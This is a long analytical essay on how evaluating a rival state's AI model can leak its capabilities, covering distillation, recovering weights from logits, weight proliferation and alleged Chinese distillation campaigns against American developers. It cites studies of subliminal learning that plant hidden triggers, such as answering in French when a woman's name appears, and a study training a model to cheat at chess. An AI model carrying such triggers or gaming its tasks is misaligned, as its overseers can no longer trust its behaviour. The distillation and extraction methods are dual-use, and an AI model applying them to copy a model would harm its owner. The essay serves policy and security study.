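# How Evaluation Access Can Transfer an AI Model's Capabilities to a Rival State: Distillation, Model Stealing and Weight Proliferation

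## What inspecting a rival's model involves and what can leak

A language model is a computer program that responds to a question or instruction by producing a likely and often useful continuation of the text. Almost everything it can do depends on its weights, a very large set of numbers that the developer sets through long and expensive training. As these models have become able to write software and carry out long technical tasks, governments have begun to ask what the strongest foreign ones can do, and the most direct way to find out is to test them. But an evaluator with access to a model can also use its answers to train another model, and a government that obtains the weights has the model itself. Capability transfer through evaluation access means that the inspecting state becomes able to build or run AI systems that it otherwise could not have built or run, or could have only later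 and at greater cost.

This subject overlaps with two older fields. Computer-security researchers study model extraction, which means using queries to copy a model's behaviour or recover its parameters (weights). Arms-control specialists have worked for decades on ways to confirm facts about an opponent's warheads without learning how to design one. A model is harder to protect than a warhead in one respect, because a thief can copy it while leaving the original in place, and the copy works just as well.

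Suppose state A announces that its newest model cannot break into a well-defended computer network without an expert's help. State B, which has its own AI developers, asks to test the model to check the claim. State A is the owner, a term that also covers a company holding a model. State B, together with any evaluators acting for it, is the inspecting state.

A might have good reasons to agree. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest that countries may want to evaluate each other's models to check that capabilities are advancing slowly, or to confirm some stated quality of a model. The main difficulties they see are making sure that the inspectors test the right model, keeping the process secure for both parties, and having tests that work. In the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a group of independent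 scientists defines verification as one party's ability to attest to the actions of another. They add that it should not compromise the AI system's security or the developer's proprietary information, and this condition causes most of the trouble between A and B.

### From prompt to text

Before a model can process a prompt, a program cuts the text into tokens, units of about a short word or part of one, taken from a fixed vocabulary that often has 100,000 entries or more. The model then passes the tokens through many layers of arithmetic in which the weights are the multipliers. At the end it has condensed the whole text so far into a single list of numbers, a vector *h*. The length of this vector, *d*, is the hidden dimension, several thousand in a large model. One last table of weights, *W*, with a row for every token in the vocabulary and *d* columns, turns the vector into scores:

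*z* = *W h*

The scores *z* are the logits, one for every possible next token. To turn them into probabilities, the program raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides by the sum of the results:

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ)

If a vocabulary has only three tokens, with logits 5, 3 and 1, their probabilities are about 87%, 12% and 1.6%. The natural logarithms of these probabilities, called log-probabilities, are about −0.14, −2.14 and −4.14. Each is lower than its logit by the same amount, so the gaps between tokens are unchanged. The program picks one token at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the computation again for the next token.

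An ordinary user sees only the chosen token. An evaluator who also sees the log-probabilities can learn that another token had a 1.6% chance of being chosen, even though it might never have come up in a few dozen samples. The evaluator would want to know this if that token began instructions for an attack.

Training sets a model's weights. The developer starts with random weights and has the model predict the next token in a piece of text. The developer then measures the error, which is minus the log of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces it. After trillions of tokens, the model predicts text well. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller dataset, then makes it follow instructions, use tools and refuse certain requests.

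According to the UN Scientific Advisory Board, the computing power used to train frontier models has roughly doubled every six months for the past decade. Training produces a file of weights. A model with 70 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary portable drive. The largest models need more space, but they too cost far more to train than to copy.

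### What an evaluation consists of

B cannot settle the matter by examining the weights, because nobody can yet tell from a model's weights whether it can hack. The UN board's scientists judge that current techniques for understanding the inner workings of frontier systems are inadequate for reliably verifying those systems to other parties. Evaluators therefore have to study what a model does, which requires a set of tasks, software that connects the model to them, and a rule for scoring.

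To test A's claim, B might bring fifty practice networks, each with a protected file that a successful intruder could read. The software gives the model its instructions, runs the commands it writes, returns the results as text and asks for the next command. A rollout is one complete attempt at one task, and it can take hundreds of calls to the model. B scores the rollout a success if the model reaches the file.

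One failure is weak evidence that a model can't do a task. If the model fails in all of *n* independent rollouts, B can be 95% confident only that its true success rate is below about 3/*n* (from (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05). Showing that the rate is below 10% takes about 30 straight failures, and showing that it is below 1% takes about 300. An inspecting state that wants to be surer of a negative claim therefore has to collect more of the model's text.

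A model trained to refuse hacking requests will score zero on the test whatever its abilities, so B will ask for a version without the refusals or for permission to fine-tune them away. B may also suspect that A has swapped in a weaker model or trained this one to do badly on tests, and will want to see the text the model writes before its answer. These are reasonable requests from someone checking A's claim, but each gives B something that ordinary users of the model don't have.

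How much access B has to ask for also depends on how the two sides word the claim. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) treats turning a governance goal into a concrete, checkable claim as a separate problem. B can't check the claim that a model "cannot break into a well-defended network" until A and B agree on which networks, how much human help and what success rate they mean. A narrowly worded claim may let B use a smaller test.

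### The levels of access

Black-box access means seeing only a model's answers. Grey-box access adds some internal quantities, such as log-probabilities. With white-box access, the evaluator sees or holds the weights. These classes contain finer levels, and what B can check and what it can take away change from one level to the next. In the table, a reasoning trace, or chain of thought, is the intermediate text that a model writes before its final answer. Activations are the numbers it computes on the way from prompt to logits, and the vector *h* is the last set of them.

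| Access | What it shows the evaluator | What it could transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only (black-box) | Whether the model completes the tasks | Examples from which another model can learn to answer in the same way |
| Answers with reasoning traces (black-box) | How the model reached a result, and sometimes whether it held back | Worked solutions, step by step, as training material |
| Log-probabilities or full logits (grey-box) | How likely a dangerous answer was, even if it never appeared | More information per token for training, and figures from which to compute the hidden dimension and some weights of the last layer |
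| Activations, or fine-tuning on the owner's machines (grey-box) | Internal signs of knowledge missing from the answers; what the model can do once its refusals are gone | Internal vectors for another model to match; use of an adapted model while access lasts |
| Weights (white-box) | Anything that the evaluator has the skill and computing power to test | The whole model |

Some researchers class access to activations and fine-tuning as white-box, but the table lists it as grey-box because the weights stay with the owner. White-box access can mean that B's experts study the weights on a machine that A controls, in a room that nothing leaves, or that they take a copy home. A loses control of the model only in the second case.

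The table ranks access by how much of the model's interior B can see. The damage also depends on how much access B gets and what B asks about. A few thousand logit vectors might give B some exact numbers from the last layer but hardly any new ability, while millions of plain answers on well-chosen subjects could improve B's own model a good deal.

### What can pass: a behavioural copy, exact parameters, the whole model

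A behavioural copy is a model that has different weights from the original but gives similar outputs to similar inputs. B makes one by distillation, which means training one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher). The copy resembles the original mainly in the areas the collected outputs cover, so B needs enough text from the areas it wants to copy. It also needs a reasonably good model to start from and computing power for the training.

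Exact parameters are actual values of the owner's weights, which B calculates from what it has observed instead of imitating the model's behaviour. B can be precise about what it has found, but it may have found very little. For example, in a model with 70 billion weights, a vocabulary of 100,000 and a hidden dimension of 8,000, the last table, *W*, holds 800 million weights. That is about 1% of the total, which is not enough to run the model.

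If B obtains all the weights and the code to run them, it has the whole model. B can then do anything with the model that A could, including fine-tuning it to remove its refusals, and A has no technical means of recalling the copy. Weight proliferation is the spread of weights to parties whose use of them the owner cannot control. The weights do not include the training data or the methods A used to make them, so B would not necessarily know how to train a successor.

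### Secrets other than capability

An inspection can also leak things that add little or nothing to B's ability to build or run a model. These include the architecture (the number of layers, the hidden dimension, the overall size), the private data of customers whose conversations went into training or sit on the same servers, and the location and capacity of the data centres. The UN board's scientists call this a "transparency-security tradeoff" and think it is most acute where basic facts such as location or computing capacity could reveal other strategically sensitive information. B might also find a prompt that defeats the model's safeguards and save it to use against A's public systems. That would be a serious security loss for A, but it would not add to B's own capabilities.

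The hidden dimension belongs on both lists because it is a trade secret about the design and also a number B needs to recover weights from logits.

The inspecting state also risks exposing secrets. Its test questions on weapons or network attacks may reveal what its experts know and which attacks they fear, and an owner who has seen them in advance can train the model to pass. The UN board's scientists therefore describe both the model and the test questions as private inputs, which would go into software that both sides have reviewed and that reports only the result. They add that current hardware is unlikely to keep such a computation confidential against every state.

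### A rival state and an ordinary customer

Companies already sell black-box access to many of their models, often to customers in other countries. If A's model is on sale, B can query it like any other customer unless the seller blocks B, so a formal inspection with only black-box access may add little to what B could collect anyway. Inspection adds much more if the model is unreleased, or if the evaluators receive things customers don't, such as reasoning traces, log-probabilities, a version that doesn't refuse requests, or a very high query limit.

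A rival state could do more with the same answers than an ordinary customer could. The UN board's scientists note that only a small number of companies have the computing power, resources and proprietary tools to develop frontier AI. A bank or hospital could store every answer it bought and still lack the means to use them at that level. A state with such companies on its territory has models that the answers could improve, and engineers who know how to do it.

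B also has a motive to copy A's capabilities, at least if B is behind. Qian writes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that evaluations over the past year have consistently placed Chinese models months behind American ones. Several people in Washington told her that the United States needs stricter export controls and measures against distillation to gain a lead long enough that it would be comfortable slowing its own development. When she asked how long that lead would have to be, nobody had a clear answer. She thinks anxiety about China goes beyond what the evidence on capabilities supports, and an anxious owner is likely to overestimate how much it would lose from an inspection. A gap of months does suggest a rough limit on that loss. Unless methods leak, B can't gain much more from A's current model than the time it would have needed to catch up with it, and B has much less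 to gain if it is ahead.

The United States restricts China's access to advanced processors. According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, Nvidia's H200 is the most advanced that Chinese buyers can get under licence. A shortage of chips limits how much a rival can train on anything it collects, but it also makes shortcuts that save computing power more valuable.

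### Where the United States and China stand

The US and China held a first round of talks on AI in September 2026 as part of their trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). At the end of Xi Jinping's state visit that month, they announced a standing dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The two official texts, quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are nearly identical except that the White House writes "Super Intelligence" where Beijing writes "AI". In a November speech, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he also expected the two sides "to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". The quotation comes from the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), and The Straits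 Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) confirms its substance. The next round was due on 27 November, according to the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*.

Exchanging test methods would help each government examine its own models, but not the other's. As of late November, neither had publicly offered to let the other examine its models. Bessent also said the two presidents had reached an understanding in Shenzhen that month that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks contains this understanding, and TechRadar reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Shih and colleagues, who include Chinese and Western researchers, published their paper on verification on 24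 November. They say the available mechanisms vary in maturity, and they expect that finding arrangements both countries can accept will take more research, more testing and the involvement of public authorities and industry.

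## Distillation: training a model on another model's outputs

State B can distil A's model by training a weaker model on its ordinary answers, because text from a capable model is good training material. A's model is called the teacher and B's the student.

### From prompts to a trained student

B starts by choosing many different prompts in the areas where its own model is weak. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) gathered prompts in two ways to try to copy ChatGPT, the chatbot of the American company OpenAI. To copy one narrow skill, answering short factual questions, they began with ten sample questions and answers. They showed ChatGPT five of these at random, asked for similar but different ones, and repeated this until they had 6,000. To copy ChatGPT's general behaviour, they used conversations that people had already posted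 on the web, so they did not have to query it.

B then collects the teacher's answers. Because a model samples its tokens at random, B can send the same prompt several times and get different answers.

B then filters the outputs. Gudibande and colleagues removed duplicate questions and non-English conversations, which cut their largest collection from about 90,000 dialogues to 50,000. Where B can check the answers, it can discard the wrong ones and train the student only on the teacher's successes. B does this sorting anyway in an evaluation, because scoring the practice break-ins shows which rollouts reached the protected file.

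The last step is fine-tuning. A program joins each prompt to its answer and trains the student to predict the answer, as in ordinary training. The prompt's tokens don't count towards the error, because B wants the student to write like the teacher, not like the person asking.

### Hard labels and soft labels

What the program compares the student's predictions with depends on B's level of access. With black-box access it has only the token that the teacher wrote, which researchers call a hard label. With grey-box access it may have the teacher's probabilities for all the tokens that could have come next, a soft label. Write *p* for the teacher's probabilities, *q* for the student's, and *a* for the token that the teacher wrote. The error, or loss, at one position in the text is then one of these:

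hard-label loss = −log *q*ₐ

soft-label loss = Σᵢ *p*ᵢ (log *p*ᵢ − log *q*ᵢ)

Suppose again that the vocabulary has three tokens and the teacher's logits are 5, 3 and 1. The student spreads its probability more widely than the teacher does.

| Token | Teacher's probability | Student's probability | Hard-label loss if the teacher writes this token | Share of the soft-label loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
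| First | 0.867 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.477 |
| Second | 0.117 | 0.30 | 1.20 | −0.110 |
| Third | 0.016 | 0.20 | 1.61 | −0.040 |

The soft-label loss is the sum of the last column, about 0.33. It would be zero if the student's probabilities matched the teacher's exactly.

With the soft label, training moves each of the student's logits in proportion to the gap between the teacher's probability and the student's, so the first goes up by 0.37 units and the other two go down by about 0.18 each. A hard label gives a rougher correction that depends on which token the teacher sampled. If it was the first, the logits move by +0.50, −0.30 and −0.20. If it was the second, they move by −0.50, +0.70 and −0.20. Averaged over the teacher's choices, these corrections equal the soft-label one exactly. Wang, Lv Kacuila and colleagues (2026) state in *The Bridge-Garden Dilemma in LLM Distillation* that, in general,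 the two losses agree in expectation, apart from a constant that does not depend on the student. With enough text, a black-box evaluator could in principle achieve the same result as one who sees the probabilities. It would take much longer, because the third token would turn up only about once in 63 samples.

Wang and colleagues found that a mixture of the two losses beat soft labels alone across several model families. Their explanation is that some tokens have to be exactly right, such as a plus sign in a derivation, and soft labels leave the student some probability of writing a wrong one. Where many words would do, soft labels preserve the variety. Text is therefore worth having even for a state that can see the probabilities, though the finding does not show that text alone is best.

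B does not need all the probabilities either. In *Effective Teacher Support for Reasoning Distillation*, Ghita and Desai (2026) trained small Qwen3 models, made by the Chinese company Alibaba, on the probabilities of a larger one. Students that saw only the teacher's 15 most likely tokens, out of a vocabulary of 151,936, did as well on a broad test of knowledge and reasoning as students that saw the whole list. A student from another model family needed about 130 tokens, and with fewer it often failed to finish its reasoning. Restricting the interface to a short list of top probabilities may therefore give the owner little protection against distillation.

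One drawback of soft labels for a rival is that the two models must divide text into the same tokens. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, avoided this requirement for models from different families by computing the loss only over the tokens that both vocabularies share. Hard labels don't have this problem, since any student can be trained on plain text.

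### Origins in model compression

Researchers developed distillation to make their own models cheaper to run. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) named the method in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* and credited earlier work by Rich Caruana and his collaborators. They worked at Google with image and speech recognisers, which choose among a fixed set of labels. They argued that the probabilities a model assigns to wrong answers are informative. A model may give a picture of a BMW only a tiny chance of being a garbage truck, but that is still far higher than the chance of it being a carrot. A student model trained on these probabilities learns which things resemble each other.

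To make the small probabilities count for more, Hinton and colleagues divided every logit by a number *T*, the temperature, before computing the probabilities. At *T* = 2, the teacher in the example above would give its three tokens 67%, 24% and 9%. In a test on handwritten digits, a large network made 67 errors and a smaller one, trained normally, made 146. When the smaller network was also trained to match the large one's soft labels at a temperature of 20, it made 74. The researchers then removed every 3 from the student's training set. After they corrected a single number in the student, it still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test, because the teacher's probabilities for images of other digits contained information about what a 3 looks like.

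Hinton and colleagues also remarked that people tend to identify a model's knowledge with its weights, but can equally treat it as a mapping from inputs to outputs. B's opportunity depends on the second view. Hinton and colleagues owned their teacher model, though, and could see all its probabilities and training data, while a rival usually can't see either.

### The teacher as grader and as author of exercises

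A teacher model can also score a student's attempts, rather than only supply outputs to imitate. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, each attempt receives a score, and training changes the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Sometimes a program can do the scoring, for instance by running code the model wrote. When no program can tell a good attempt from a bad one, developers use another model, called a reward model, to score the attempts.

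B could use A's model to grade its own student's attempts. Even a single-digit grade would give B information about the student's own mistakes, which a collection of the teacher's finished answers may not cover. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) used Claude Sonnet 4.6, a commercial model from the American company Anthropic, as a judge in this way. To make a Qwen model cheat at computer chess, they rewarded it for winning games and for the severity of its cheating, which Claude rated from 0 to 6. They used these rewards to tune an addition to the Qwen model's internal numbers until it tried to cheat in nearly every game.

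A live judge has to stay available throughout training because the attempts it judges keep changing. B could instead collect a large batch of verdicts once and train its own reward model on them, which would let it keep using A's judgement after the inspectors left.

Grading can be much finer than one mark per attempt. In on-policy distillation, the student writes an attempt, the teacher gives its own probabilities at every token, and training moves the student towards them. The student is corrected on text it produces itself, including its mistakes. B can do this only if A's interface returns probabilities for text B supplies, so it counts as grey-box access.

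A teacher model can also write reinforcement learning tasks for the student. Each task consists of an instruction, an environment to work in and a way to check the result, such as a programming problem with a set of tests. B could ask A's model for thousands of these and run the tests on its own machines. B gets only the problems from A, and the student has to find its own solutions. Gudibande and colleagues note that the target model's ability puts a rough ceiling on a student that imitates it, but this ceiling doesn't apply to a student that learns from tests. B needs more computing power for this method, since the student may need a great many attempts at each problem, but it needs few tokens from A.

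### Drawing out an ability or adding one

A student picks up the teacher's format, tone and habits, including its mistakes. It also picks up the teacher's refusals. Gudibande and colleagues found that their copies of ChatGPT produced less toxic text as the amount of training data grew, because the copies learned to decline in the same way. This would not happen if the inspecting state had obtained a version of the teacher without refusals. The student learns nothing about the teacher's design or training data, and it does not gain abilities that were absent from the answers B collected.

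Abilities are harder to account for, because a student can improve in two ways. Elicitation means drawing out an ability the student already had, at least in part, but did not use reliably. Transfer, in the strict sense, means giving it an ability it lacked. A model trained on a large part of the internet may contain most of what it needs to solve a problem and still fail because it lacks a method, which a few thousand examples may be enough to teach. Gudibande and colleagues favor the view that pre-training, the long first phase of predicting text, is the main source of a model's abilities, and that fine-tuning mostly teaches the model to draw on what it already has. They also warn that a student trained on confident answers to questions it cannot answer may only learn to guess confidently.

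Transferring even a tiny ability can take a lot of training data. Dubiński and colleagues invented a skill that no model could have seen before, predicting the output of a random network with 420 parameters that turns four numbers into four others. With 128 worked examples in the prompt, their Qwen model did worse than guessing the average answer every time. It took five passes through 50,000 training examples for the model's predictions to account for 92% of the variation in the outputs.

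This helps to explain why a strong student gains more from less. In the worked example, the correction to each logit was the difference between the two models' probabilities, so the student has nothing to learn where it already agrees with the teacher. In *TIP*, Xu, Sang and colleagues (2026) sorted the tokens that students wrote during on-policy distillation, mostly on mathematics problems. In roughly 40 to 47% of positions, the student was confident and agreed with the teacher, and it learned almost nothing from these. In another 3 to 15%, the student was confident but the teacher disagreed. Training on these alone, fewer than a tenth of all tokens, worked nearly as well as training on everything. A strong student may need to learn only a few decisions from an answer, while a weak one also has to learn the routine steps between them.

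Gudibande and colleagues' narrow experiment suggests that a stronger student learns more from the same training data. Training on the same 6,000 factual questions raised a model with 7 billion weights from 17% to 22% on a standard test, and one with 13 billion from 20% to 27%. ChatGPT, the teacher, scored 31%, so the larger student closed 7 of the 11 points separating it from the teacher, and the smaller one 5 of 14. That is only one pair of models, and a strong student also has less left to gain. A rival that trails by a few months can use the teacher's answers efficiently. A country with weak models could gain far more, but it would need much more than the answers to do so.

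### Does imitation copy ability or only style?

Gudibande and colleagues disputed the belief, common in early 2023, that anyone could cheaply match ChatGPT by training an open model on its answers. They trained models with 1.5 to 13 billion weights on up to 150 million tokens of imitation data. In a blind comparison, about 70 crowd workers judged about 70% of the best copy's answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better.

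Training on the broad collection of conversations did not improve the copies' scores on any automatic test of knowledge, coding or problem-solving, and sometimes lowered them. On the factual questions, the 7-billion-parameter model fell from 17% to 10%. The training did change the copies' style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the model did so 13% of the time before the training and 81% after it, and nearly all the copy's answers now had an authoritative tone. One of its answers, on a technical point about machine learning, was well organised and entirely wrong. Gudibande and colleagues attribute the lack of improvement to having about a thousandth as much data as goes into pre-training, too little to fill the gap in what the models knew. A state that judges its copy by how it reads could overestimate its abilities, as the crowd workers did, and so could an owner who notices that a rival's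 model sounds like its own.

However, I would not apply the conclusion in the title to an inspection. The broad data came from everyday conversations, and nobody had selected them for difficulty or removed wrong answers. When the same researchers trained their models on data for one skill, that skill improved. They also said that they had not tried using a teacher as a grader or better ways of choosing prompts, and that better base models would help more than extra data.

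Since then developers have built reasoning models, which write a long reasoning trace before they answer. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek fine-tuned smaller models from Alibaba and the American company Meta on text from its own reasoning model, R1, and the smaller models became much better at mathematics. They already knew the algebra, and the text taught them to keep going, check results and abandon wrong approaches, habits that a fairly small amount of text can teach. This is mostly elicitation, so it is consistent with the finding that modest amounts of text don't pass on a large stock of facts, but it contradicts the broader claim that imitation cannot improve problem-solving. Xu and colleagues now describe distillation as a primary driver of the rapid growth in what small models can do.

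A serious evaluation of hacking ability produces useful data for distillation, because it records a model working through difficult, many-step tasks in one field and separates successful attempts from failed ones with a score. With enough of this data, B should expect gains in hacking but little improvement in other fields.

### Unrelated data and the starting model

One result seems to threaten even this limit. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a model can pass on a trait through unrelated data, an effect they named subliminal learning, and *Nature* published the work in 2026. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. An experimenter instructs the teacher to love cats and then asks it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. A filter deletes every reply that contains anything but numbers. The student trains on the remaining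 replies and is then much more likely than before to name the cat as its favourite animal.

Cloud and colleagues found that this worked when teacher and student came from the same base model, meaning the same set of weights before fine-tuning, but not between a GPT-4.1 teacher and a Qwen student. In their mathematical explanation, a teacher that loves cats differs from its base model by a small shift in the weights, which also slightly changes the numbers it writes. When a student with the same starting weights learns to write those numbers, its weights move partly in the same direction, and it picks up the fondness for cats. In a model with different starting weights, the same number patterns need not have any connection with cats.

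Dubiński and colleagues tested whether abilities can also pass this way. They took a Qwen model that counted the letters in a phrase correctly 27.3% of the time and trained it on a better counter's answers to unrelated instructions. With hard labels, meaning the plain text of the answers, its accuracy rose to 59.8%. For the invented skill with the random network, hard labels taught the student only to answer in the right format. With soft labels, which include the teacher's probabilities, it accounted for 38% of the variation, compared with the teacher's 92%. Plain text was therefore enough to elicit a latent ability, but the new skill transferred only in part, and only when the student could see probabilities.

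B is in a different position if it has its own base model. When Dubiński and colleagues gave the letter-counter's unrelated answers to a Nemotron model from the American company Nvidia, it scored 9.5%, no better than the 9.8% it had scored before. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, also found no transfer of animal preferences in either direction between Qwen and OLMo, an American model.

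Other experiments have found a weak effect between different models. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), a Llama student trained on a million number sequences from a cat-loving Qwen model named cats in a few percent of its answers, up from none in 1,000, compared with 57 to 80% for a Qwen student. Tang and colleagues trained many small research models. With hard labels, the trait often passed between models with different starting weights, but the typical gain was a small fraction of the gain between models with the same starting weights. With soft labels, it passed in 26 of 30 pairs of different models, sometimes more strongly than from a teacher with the student's own base. The traits were preferences for things like bears, mostly in models far smaller than any a government would want to inspect. The effect is also fragile. Nief and colleagues saw it disappear when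 they trained all of a student's weights instead of a small add-on, or when they changed the standing instructions at the start of the conversation, although Tang and colleagues did get it with full training.

This is fairly good news for an owner whose rival has its own base model. Answers about chemistry will not teach B's model to break into networks, and A can estimate the loss from hard labels by looking at the subjects of the answers. That estimate is less reliable for soft labels. Ordinary distillation, where the text is about the skill itself, doesn't depend on a shared base. The Nemotron model that learned nothing from the counter's unrelated answers reached 80.9% after training directly on letter-counting problems.

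The exception is a rival whose model was built from the same base model as the one under inspection, which can happen when companies publish a base model's weights and others build on them. If A fine-tuned a published model and B starts from that same published model, training on even harmless-looking answers from A's model could transfer some of what A added, and deleting every mention of the subject from those answers would not prevent it.

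The same channel could work against B. Dubiński and colleagues trained a teacher to answer in French whenever the prompt contained a woman's name. Students with the same base model, trained only on the teacher's number sequences and the probabilities behind them, answered 23.5% of such prompts in French and none of the others. An owner who expected its model's answers to end up in a rival's training data might try to plant a more harmful rule. Number sequences would probably transfer very little of that rule between models with different bases. But Tang and colleagues cite two other 2026 studies in which preferences did pass between model families through ordinary prose that the researchers had filtered, and an inspecting state would mostly collect prose.

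## The alleged large-scale copying of American models, 2024 to 2026

No state is publicly known to have inspected a rival's AI model, so the best evidence of what query access can transfer between rival countries comes from companies. Since January 2025, American developers, and later the US government, have accused Chinese developers of training their models on answers from American models. The Chinese developers had only black-box access, which is less than an inspecting state would ask for, and in most of the alleged cases the seller's terms forbade even that access.

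### OpenAI's charge against DeepSeek

When DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, the model competed with OpenAI's reasoning model o1, and DeepSeek said that it had spent far less. On 29 January OpenAI said that DeepSeek might have "inappropriately" built on the output of OpenAI's models, according to Axios' *OpenAI says DeepSeek may have "inappropriately" used its models' output* (2025). Semafor's *OpenAI accuses DeepSeek of training competitor on its model* (2025) reports that OpenAI also told the Financial Times it had seen evidence of distillation, which breaches its terms of service. OpenAI was still reviewing the signs and did not say how many queries were involved.

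DeepSeek has denied parts of the charge. In a statement quoted in Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, the company says it pre-trained V3, the model underneath R1, only on web pages and e-books. It concedes that some of those pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, but says it did not add such text on purpose. During *Nature*'s review of the R1 paper, DeepSeek's researchers told the referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025). DeepSeek has not published the training data, so outsiders can't check either statement. Neither statement rules out other uses of an American model, such as having it grade R1's attempts.

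Some Chinese models identify themselves as ChatGPT or Claude, which is often cited as evidence of copying. Fine-tuning on ChatGPT's or Claude's answers would cause this, but ordinary web text might too, which weakens the evidence.

### Anthropic's counts

Anthropic published the first detailed figures in February 2026. *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reported over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and attributed them to three Chinese developers. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the developers got access through resellers that pool many accounts and pass along their customers' requests.

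| Company | Exchanges with Claude | What the prompts sought | How Anthropic identified the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning on varied tasks; grades for use in reinforcement learning; harmless replies to politically sensitive questions | Accounts that acted in step and shared payment methods; request data that led to individual researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Multi-step work with software tools; coding and data analysis; operating a computer; image understanding | Request data that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
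| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and the use of tools over many steps | Request data and infrastructure; timing that matched the company's public product plans |

MiniMax accounts for about four-fifths of the total, and DeepSeek, the best known of the three, for less than 1%. The average account handled fewer than 700 exchanges, which would be normal for a busy programmer. Anthropic says the pattern across accounts revealed the campaigns, because near-identical prompts on one narrow skill arrived tens of thousands of times.

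The MiniMax case is the most informative about transfer. Anthropic found the campaign while it was still running, before MiniMax had released the model it was training. Within 24 hours of Anthropic releasing a new version of Claude, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it, which suggests that MiniMax was benefiting from the answers.

In June 2026 Anthropic accused a fourth company, Alibaba. The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), an American think tank, gives the figures in *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, published in October. Alibaba allegedly made over 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June, or some 640,000 a day. SCSP puts the total for the four companies at 44.8 million or more. It warns that the counts are Anthropic's allegations and that nobody has independently verified them.

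Anthropic published its conclusions without the underlying logs, so readers have to trust it about who was behind the accounts. It also competes with the companies it accuses, and in the same post it argues that the campaigns strengthen the case for restricting chip exports to China, a policy it has long supported. The larger limitation is that Anthropic could see only the questions and answers. Any filtering of those answers, or training on them, took place on the accused companies' own machines. The counts are therefore good evidence that these companies collected Claude's output, but only indirect evidence of what their models gained from it.

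### The security agencies' advisory

The US government made similar accusations in 2026. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wrote in April of "industrial-scale campaigns" by foreign actors to copy American models. On 8 September the NSA, CISA and FBI published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), which named the four companies above and two more, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies said that the six had extracted billions of tokens from variants of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, "likely" with the Chinese government's awareness, but did not claim that Beijing had ordered it.

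The advisory also includes details missing from Anthropic's counts. The agencies say that StepFun used American models to improve its own model's coding, and that Alibaba wanted better customer-service dialogue and software engineering. According to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026), they also say that by mid-2026 Z.AI had taken billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to develop its models' reasoning. They advise American companies to monitor accounts more closely and to alter their answers to suspected copiers.

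The agencies made a stronger claim than Anthropic about the importance of distillation. They called it the "critical core" of the six companies' model development rather than a supplement. They based this on the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, which don't establish the claim. Billions of tokens would make a large fine-tuning dataset, but developers pre-train on trillions. The agencies report no measurement of how much any Chinese model improved.

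The advisory's dates are also inconsistent. The agencies say DeepSeek used twelve American models "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train R1 and V3. But V3 came out in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, before most of the listed models were released. Claude 3.7 appeared in February 2025 and Grok 4 in July. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in late September, both after the agencies' own window. Only GPT-4, GPT-4o and perhaps one of their smaller variants could have helped to train the original R1.

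The agencies may have meant the revised versions of both models that DeepSeek released during 2025, which would be an innocent explanation for part of the discrepancy. GPT-5 would still have come out too late for a period that ended in mid-2025. Perhaps the agencies had sound evidence that DeepSeek queried all twelve models but attached it to the wrong products. Even then, the list cannot show that R1's original success, which started the dispute, depended on answers from American models.

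The agencies' claim that Moonshot extracted "significant" data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3 is also open to question. Anthropic's safety report on Fable 5 dates from June 2026, and Moonshot released K3 in July, according to Jamestown's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use*. Nathan Lambert, who trains open models at the Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit, judged in *How distillation is used today* that Fable 5 had probably come too late to affect K3. His essay was published in August, before the advisory. Fine-tuning in the last weeks before a release is possible, and MiniMax showed how quickly a company can switch teacher models, so the claim isn't absurd, but the agencies have not published the evidence needed to support it.

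### What Chinese researchers have published

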